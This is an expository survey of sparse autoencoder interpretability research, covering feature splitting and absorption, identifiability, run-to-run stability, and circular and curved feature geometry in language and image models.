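The columns of W are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Researchers call an entry of z, together with its direction, a latent. A latent is active on an input if its entry is above zero. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, writes the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over many activations, as

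loss = ‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, weighted by λ. If nothing favoured a sparse z, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Researchers judge a trained dictionary by its reconstruction, its sparsity, and whether anyone can describe its latents. Reconstruction is usually measured as the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains. Sparsity is the average number of latents active per input, known as L0. Researchers have to choose L0 in some form before training, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) warns that the wrong choice leads to incorrect features. To describe a latent, a person or a language model reads inputs that activate it and writes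 a description. A good description predicts which new inputs will activate the latent. The training loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so the latents of a well-trained dictionary may still be hard to describe.

### Two variables, two latents or four

Rotating all the activations does not change the lowest loss a dictionary can reach, because the dictionary's directions can rotate with them. A sparse autoencoder can therefore fit code A, which has one variable per neuron, and code B, its rotated version, equally well. This is an advantage over looking at single neurons, but it does not guarantee that the latents will represent the variables a and b.

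The four activations in code A are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two latents can rebuild them exactly if the constant is (−1, −1). One latent adds 2 along the first axis when a is +1, and the other adds 2 along the second axis when b is +1. The entries of z then sum to 4, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 2.

With four latents, another solution lowers the average sum from 2 to 1.41. Its constant is zero and one latent points at each activation, so every input needs a single latent with an entry of √2. Each latent stands for a combination, such as "a is +1 and b is −1", and none stands for a alone. Both solutions average one active latent per input, so L0 does not distinguish them.

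The larger dictionary also makes the product ab easy to read, since two of its latents are active only when ab is +1. But the encoder's ReLU performs the nonlinear step needed to compute ab, so these latents are not evidence that the network itself computes the product.

The sparsity standard also rules out some codes that are easy to read. Suppose a layer holds a hundred independent ±1 variables along a hundred perpendicular directions. Linear probes would read each one perfectly, but a dictionary with one latent per variable would need about fifty active latents for a typical input. Under this standard, a distributed code counts as understood only if it is sparse in some other set of directions.

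### Splitting, absorption and dense latents

The change from two latents to four resembles feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in larger dictionaries into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found that some latents in larger dictionaries carry information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others only give a sparser description of information it already had.

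In a related effect called absorption, a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may be inactive on "short" because a latent for that word covers the case instead. Someone who used the general latent to detect words beginning with S would miss some of them, and might wrongly conclude that the network had not represented their first letter.

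Dorrell derives both effects from the loss. For two latents, the derivation subtracts the average from the second latent's entry and rescales the result so that "off" becomes −1. At an optimum, the negative cosine of the angle between the two latents' directions must lie within the range these values take when the first latent is off. If the latents are sparse and independent, that range covers everything from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed.

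Suppose the first latent represents "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, which would make the two directions identical, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both latents. It can replace "dog" with one latent per breed, or keep a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors. In either case the latents become mutually exclusive, even if the network represents both concepts at the same time.

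Variables that are active much of the time cause a different distortion. Sun and colleagues found latents in the language model Gemma 2 that were active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and came in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell shows why for data that vary along a single line. When λ is small, the best dictionary uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise uses two with opposite directions. A researcher could easily mistake the two halves of one variable for two concepts. The pairs disappear if entries of z can be negative.

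With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss gives a separate latent to every ray of data from the constant b, and in the extreme case to every activation. The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts a network has. Under the same loss, activations within a distance λ of b need no latent. A feature that varies widely while the existing latents are off can also stay in the unexplained remainder indefinitely, so the remainder may contain real structure as well as noise.

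Dorrell tested these conditions on an existing autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The 3,700 sufficiently active latents form about 14 million pairs, none of which violated the pairwise condition on the training data, a collection of English web text. There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations also increased as Dorrell moved to more distant layers. A latent for French loan words, which are rare in English, was active across much of the French text. Another, which responded to islands and beaches in the training data, was active on nested indentation in code.

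Passing the test shows that a dictionary is close to optimal under its loss, not that it matches the network's own variables. Failures are more useful in practice because they take little effort to find and indicate that a description written for one kind of text may not hold for another.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most K of M fixed directions, which they call atoms, and that the atoms occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than K latents per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs.

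Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and rebuild activations only approximately. A second theorem covers this case. Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

p ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

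Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larone. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave an overlap of at most 15 percent and typically 1 percent, so similarity between the collections does not explain all of the overlap between dictionaries.

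The theory also predicts that general concepts lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. The table covers the latent that best detected words beginning with "a" in one of the models. For each of four possible beginnings, it gives the percentage of cases in which that latent was active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
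| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At the middle size, separate latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases. In the largest dictionary, the general latent returned alongside specific ones. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. Likewise, in code A, a limit of one active latent per input forces the dictionary to represent combinations, while a limit of two lets it represent a and b separately.

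This result is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot hold both "dog" and "labrador", because the two concern different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes the size of the entries, so one merged direction always gives a lower loss than two that overlap. Peng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents but don't penalize their size.

The experiments support the theory but do not prove that atoms exist. About 30 percent of the directions had no consistent match, and other theories might also predict that common latents persist. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the inner layers of language models next.

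### Concepts that extend across an image or a phrase

A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each activation separately. Image models produce one activation for each patch of a picture, so nothing in training encourages the dictionary to describe neighbouring patches in the same way. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged. In statistical terms, training optimizes for the most probable codes, assuming that the concepts in each patch are independent of those in other patches. Real patches are not independent. In the image model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than random patches from the same picture did. With standard autoencoders, the area where a latent for something like grass activated often had holes or covered only part of the region.

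Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each code into a smooth part, trained to be similar between neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. They first tested it on artificial data with known concepts, in 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of autoencoder. The spatial version located each concept more accurately than the standard version in every comparison for three of the types, and in 85 percent of comparisons for the fourth. But for three of the four types, its reconstruction was never better than the standard version's.

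For each category in a set of photographs with labelled regions, the researchers compared the accuracy of the best latent with that of a linear probe. For TopK autoencoders, the spatial version raised this relative score from 57.5 to 65.4, again with worse reconstruction. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't always mean better concepts. However, the artificial data had the general kind of spatial structure that the method assumes, and the labels on the photographs are people's categories, which the network may not share.

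Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) asked in *Beyond a Bag of Features* whether the set of active latents behaves like a list of properties. If it does, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …", and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active without adjectives switched off when adjectives were added, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

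Wide enough autoencoders kept the expected latents on artificial data built from known features, so the method can pass this test. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause of the lost latents on real text, because autoencoders designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the latents lost in the middle of the network had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself, so the model may have used that information before it disappeared.

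Some of the change may also correctly reflect what the model does. A latent for "noun directly after an article", for example, ought to switch off when an adjective comes between them. The experiment is good evidence against reading the active latents as a list of the object's properties, but weaker evidence that the dictionary misdescribes the activation.

### When the data determine the dictionary

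If two training runs on the same data can give different dictionaries, there is no obvious reason to treat either as the network's own set of concepts. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents.

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation may have more than one code. In a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and √2 times the third. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for unique codes, which uses the dictionary's spark. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights not all zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m active latents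 each. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which the spark rules out. In the example the spark is 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only among codes with at most one active latent.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would produce the same dictionary and the same codes, to within a small error, after reordering latents and flipping signs. They prove that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on a share of the inputs. Two runs could therefore learn identical directions but assign different concepts to the same sentence.

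A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, prevents this. It requires every sparse code z to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, so that small sets of directions are nearly perpendicular. A pair of opposite latents breaks the rule, because equal amounts of both cancel out to zero. Checking every possible set of latents is infeasible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that arise when they pool the active latents of two observed inputs. They prove that the codes are then nearly identifiable for that kind of data. They also require that no two latents always occur together, since nothing in the data could separate them.

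### Directions that change and subspaces that recur

To measure how much dictionaries change between runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random starting point. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any direction in that run's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table compares latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5 percent.

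| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positions in the text where active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective dimensions, as a share of the layer's | 80–81% | 59–65% |

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often.

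The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. That subspace covers about 60 percent of the layer's effective dimensions, and subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. More specific evidence of shared structure comes from a classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one run, which worked almost equally well on other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often learn different directions within a shared region. This could be because a concept fills a plane or a curved surface, which many sets of directions describe equally well. Requiring individual directions to recur would wrongly dismiss such a concept as an artefact.

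The finding fits reasonably well with the theory of atomic features, which also predicts that common features will recur more reliably than rare ones. But both studies use a loose standard for a match. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so in code A the direction for a would count as a match for the direction of "a and b are both +1". Unrelated directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a match there shows that the two latents are related, but not that they mean the same thing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter test, in which the encoder and decoder must both pair the same two latents, each with a similarity above 0.7.

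### Known and unknown concepts

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that studies of sparse autoencoders often conflate: that the dictionary recovers a specified structure, that people can interpret its latents, that the latents take part in the model's own computation, and that the latents are useful for a task. A dictionary may satisfy one of these claims but not another.

For a known concept, simpler methods often do at least as well as dictionary latents. In a benchmark on controlling a model's output language, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. In classification, stronger baselines trained on the original activations reduced the apparent advantage of latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend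 starting with a supervised probe when the concept is known.

The best argument for dictionaries is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents from one dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Splitting and instability matter less for this purpose because a discovered latent is only a hypothesis. Even a fragment of a concept can help researchers decide what to label and then test with probes and interventions. But failing to find a latent for a concept does not show that the network lacks it, since the dictionary may have split the concept, absorbed it or left it in the remainder.

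### Controls for a claim about a dictionary

Retraining from different starting points shows which latents depend on chance, but a latent that recurs may still have the wrong description. Synthetic data with known features let researchers check directly how many a method recovers. In one such test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the features with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4 percent with 50. These tests show how sensitive a method is to its settings, but the synthetic activations are usually constructed as sparse sums, so the tests can't show that activations in real networks are sparse sums too.

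An untrained network is as important a baseline for dictionaries as for probes. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on language models with random weights could score about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. A high score may therefore reflect structure in the text.

Interventions need a control for the remainder. If researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction and change one latent at the same time, they also delete everything the dictionary failed to explain. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that keeps it:

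h_new = h + W(z_new − z)

Only the chosen latents change, so the effect no longer includes damage from poor reconstruction. The edited activation may still be one the network would never produce.

To measure how much the remainder matters, one can run the model on reconstructed activations and record how much worse it predicts the next word. A small increase in loss is hard to judge by itself, but it can be converted into the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 5 percent then leaves the model no better than one trained with 38 percent of the compute, because 1.05⁻²⁰ is about 0.38. A dictionary can explain most of the variance in the activations and still cause a large loss in equivalent compute. This measure doesn't test understanding, however, because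 a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

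## Circles, helices and other shapes: tests of the linear assumption

Sparse dictionaries and most probes are designed to find features that lie along directions. A direction suits a quantity that only increases or decreases, but the days of the week form a cycle. If a network placed them along one line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends although they are neighbours. On a circle, every day can be equally far from the next, but a circle needs two dimensions. Researchers have found circles and more complicated curves in trained networks, but disagree about whether these shapes refute the linear representation hypothesis.

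### Weekdays and months on circles

By 2022, researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found separate groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

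A two-dimensional plot cannot by itself show that a feature is two-dimensional, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent, while directions for different dog breeds would never be active together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it in either way.

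The pair (a, b) is reducible in both code A and code B, because the two variables are independent and the test checks every rotation. Reducibility also depends on the number of points. Four equally common seasons, spaced evenly around a circle, form the same square as code B, so the test would split them into two independent binary variables. Seven evenly spaced days cannot be split this way under any rotation.

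Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts in whichever rotation makes it smallest:

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around some straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. A score combining the two ranked days of the week 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents. The test is therefore useful for shortlisting candidates, but several groups that nobody could interpret scored higher than days of the week. Engels and colleagues do not know whether those groups mean something or whether interpretable features of this kind are rare.

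Both scores are purely statistical, so the researchers also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, even though it has the circles.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map activations onto a circle. They moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the starting day, but because the rest of the activation was averaged out, it does not show that the models normally rely on the circle alone. When the researchers tried positions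 inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

Interventions in the plane that the dictionary found also worked, although it was found without day labels. In layer 8 of Mistral, they scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for interventions using a probe trained directly on the activations (a more negative score means a stronger preference for the new answer). When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the dictionary's plane scored −2.32 and the probe trained on activations scored 0.03.

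Even if a model represents the days of the week as seven points in a ring, they might still be seven separate features. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Olah suggested looking at intermediate values. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, this favours a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next one. They only plotted these points, so whether the model uses the positions in between remains open.

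### Helices, onions and a curve for counting

A helix adds a straight axis to a circle. With a period of ten, for example, the number n could have the coordinates

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The axis gives the size of the number and the circle gives its last digit. A linear probe for n would score perfectly without detecting the circle. Lee and colleagues list several spirals of this general kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported one in 2025 for the numbers in two-digit addition, in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Lei and Cooper reported one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

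Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, depart more clearly from linearity. According to Lee and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that such networks use concentric layers, like those of an onion, to encode an item's position in the sequence. If one value occupies a ring of radius 1 and another a ring of radius 2, no straight line separates the rings, because one surrounds the other, but the squared distance from the centre, h₁² + h₂², distinguishes them.

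The most detailed case in a large language model concerns line breaks. To predict the next word in text with limited line width, a model has to compute whether that word still fits on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

After the model's first layer, a linear probe predicts the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of their variance. This shape cannot be inferred from the probe's R². If counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, the same as for a more flexible set of probes with one output for each count.

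When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. If the model placed 150 counts along one line, it would have to pack neighbouring counts closely together or make the activations for high counts very large. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without very large activations or so many dimensions. It also produces what the researchers call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts' activations falls below zero and then rises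 again as the counts move apart. Olah had warned in 2024 that the smaller components of such a curve might be essential to its geometry, although they look like noise.

The curve also lets an attention head detect when the count is approaching the line's width, which the model represents on a second curve. The head's weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before this step, the cosine similarity between matching points is at most about 0.25, and afterwards it is close to 1. A linear step could not do this with a one-dimensional code, which it can only stretch or shift. The explanation is convincing because it connects the curve to specific weights that use it. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary is enough to decide whether to break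 the line.

The researchers had first tried probing and patching without a dictionary and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, much as the early Othello probes were trained to detect black and white.

### Whether a circle counts as linear

Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, because no single direction represents the day. But the circle fits Olah's definition, which requires only that features add together and scale with intensity. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, so the ray's angle can represent the day and distance along it can represent intensity. GPT-2 roughly matches this description, because one component varies with intensity and changes the circle's radius, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

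Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Whether a perfect weekday circle counts as linearly readable depends on the definition. Day k, numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, lies at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The table gives the best result a linear readout can achieve.

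| What the readout has to produce | Best result |
|---|---|
| The cosine and sine of the day's angle | Exact |
| The name of the day, from the largest of seven weighted sums | 7 of 7 |
| Whether the day is at the weekend | 7 of 7 |
| Whether the day is Monday, Wednesday or Friday | 5 of 7 |
| The day's number, from 0 to 6 | R² of 0.66 |

A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a threshold can select only consecutive days. The day's number is hard to read linearly because it drops from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday. Whether the seven points count as linear therefore depends on how a researcher turns "day of the week" into numbers. Both sides agree that the points form a circle, so more data about its shape would not settle the dispute.

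The onion code, by contrast, violates Olah's definition as well as the one-dimensional one if a longer vector in the same direction stands for a different position in the sequence, because length then no longer measures intensity.

For interventions, the number of dimensions matters more than whether the representation is called linear. If the base is Monday, at (1, 0), and the source is Thursday, at about (−0.90, 0.43), replacing only the first coordinate gives (−0.90, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Thursday. Distributed alignment search with a rotation can therefore handle the circle if the researcher allows the variable two dimensions.

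### Moving along a curve

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points in any order, so drawing one through the seven days of the week proves very little. A good test starts with a stated shape and coordinates along it, such as a circle on which each day adds a seventh of a turn. Researchers must then show that moving along the shape changes the output in the expected order, and that moving across it does not work as well. They must also predict where new points will fall. Geiger and colleagues give a general reason for this last requirement by tying the value of a computational explanation to prediction and generalization.

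In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of movement in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged its activations across all questions with the same answer. They then fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities.

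Moving along the activation curve from one day to another shifted the output smoothly through the days in between. Moving along a straight line instead made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave an unrelated word a higher probability than any day. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22 percent of the radius from the centre, far from the activations that weekdays normally produce.

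The researchers also measured how closely distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation for distances along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this agreement may come from how the curves were fitted. If both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order in steps of similar length, distances along both will be roughly proportional to the number of letters between two points. The steering result has a similar weakness, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. A path of straight segments through the same averages would be a useful control. In the more informative reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for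 activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, and the activations they found traced the bend of the activation curve.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related result for a model whose predictions should match a distribution with a particular mean. Steering in a straight line from one mean to another pushed the predictions far from any distribution with the right spread, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer.

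The "very early" and "very late" phrases remain the best example of a prediction about new points. A stricter test would fit the circle without any Wednesday activations, predict where Wednesday should lie, and check whether inserting the predicted point makes the model answer as if the day were Wednesday.

### How dictionaries tile a curve

A sparse dictionary can rebuild a circle accurately without containing anything that resembles one. Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Two latents are enough if the constant is (−1, −1), and the entries of the code then add up to 2 on average. Now set the constant to zero and use N evenly spaced latents, with an angle δ = 2π/N between neighbours. Each point needs only the two nearest latents, and the average sum of their entries is

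(2/δ) · tan(δ/2)

This equals 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The standard sparsity penalty therefore always favours more latents, but the gain soon becomes tiny. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes the same behaviour in trained autoencoders, whose latents covered a circle with ever shorter arcs.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. By their definition, a dictionary captures a curve if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Tiling can be shattering, in which different latents cover separate stretches of the curve, or dilution, in which many overlapping latents each contribute to reconstructing it. In artificial data made from known shapes, capture was best with a limit of about four active latents per input. Lower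 limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Even these needed many more latents for each curve than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that followed the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that followed the decade. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a simpler example, in which ten latents cover the 150 counts, usually with two active at a time. Someone who read these latents individually might report ten separate features for ten ranges of line length.

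To recover the curve, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate days, colours and temperatures, but that they could separate them using statistics on which latents are active together. Latents that cover distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions, but they consistently avoid being active at the same time. The comparison was small, with only three latents for each concept. Applied to a whole dictionary, the statistical method recovered the curves for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the pattern.

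### Recovering whole subspaces

Other methods make the subspace the basic unit from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions. For an activation x, the model computes a short vector z_g for each block g, keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors, and adds up their contributions:

x̂ = sum of z_g D_g over the k active blocks

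D_g contains the directions for the block. The length of z_g shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where the input lies on the concept's shape. A standard sparse autoencoder has only one number per feature to represent both.

The block methods recovered each shape's contribution to artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard autoencoder. The data matched the block model's assumptions, so the result shows how well the method works when those assumptions hold.

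On the image model DINOv3, larger blocks always improved reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues instead compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to transmit the activations. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to identify the active parts. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 separate directions are active takes about 239. The total was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used about three on average.

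Earlier work on InceptionV1, an older image model, found neurons that each detect curves at particular orientations. A single block covered all the orientations. About 59 percent of its variance followed a pattern that repeats every 360 degrees, and another 18 percent followed one that repeats every 180 degrees. The second pattern explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

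Several simple features that usually occur together also take fewer bits to transmit as a group, so a lower bit count does not prove that a block is one irreducible feature. A block also identifies only the subspace, so researchers still have to find the shape inside it and test whether the network uses that shape.

Several related methods make different assumptions:

- *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets the number of dimensions vary from group to group.
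- *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activation space as a collection of local regions, each with a few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues object that this assigns each activation to one region, while real activations may be sums of several concepts. On their artificial data it scored 0.38, which rose to 0.88 when they added the regions' contributions together.
- *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the whole space into separate subspaces. In its toy models this became impossible when there were too few dimensions, because the network stored the less frequent groups of features in overlapping subspaces.
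- *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots, where one block can hold a variable such as the position of the robot's hand.

### Why networks might favour linear codes

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) use the transformer architecture to try to explain why linear methods often succeed. Attention heads copy information through linear maps, and the final score for each word is a weighted sum of the last activation's entries. They prove that if such a map can read a feature in every context, the relevant information lies in a single subspace shared by all contexts. This follows because a readout w·h doesn't change when h moves perpendicular to w, so only the part of h along w matters.

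The theorem assumes that a linear map can read the feature, so it does not show that every feature a network uses is linear. The blocks of neurons between attention layers can extract products such as ab, which no linear map can read. The theorem also guarantees a subspace rather than a single direction, so it is compatible with circles.

Their experiment supports this narrower reading. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In other runs the network developed a circular code, and the linear probe also succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear readout can use a nonlinear code without having to.

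Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how linear representations form during training. Their data have two binary variables, such as shape and colour. They measure the direction from circles to squares among red objects and again among blue ones, and call the cosine similarity between the two directions abstraction. When abstraction is 1, the same direction represents shape for both colours.

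Abstraction falls when the activation also depends on the product of the two variables. In code A, the direction for a is the same for both values of b. If a third neuron with activation ab is added, the direction becomes (2, 0, 2) when b is +1 and (2, 0, −2) when b is −1. These two directions are perpendicular, so abstraction is zero.

For a simple network without nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues derived the value that abstraction reaches at the end of training:

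α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x is the strength of the product relative to that of shape in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in the training targets. If both are 0.25, abstraction ends at 0.6. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is zero and abstraction reaches 1. Training can therefore produce a perfectly linear code from inputs that include the product, but only if the targets exclude it. Greater depth helps, while activation functions weaken the effect. In DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, removing the nonlinear step made the directions more consistent.

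This theory covers binary variables, so it makes no prediction about weekdays. The data can also favour curves. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work that traces the weekday circle to how often the names of different days occur in similar contexts. As Lee and colleagues point out, several earlier proofs that training favours linear codes apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers.

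### Stating a linearity claim so that it can fail

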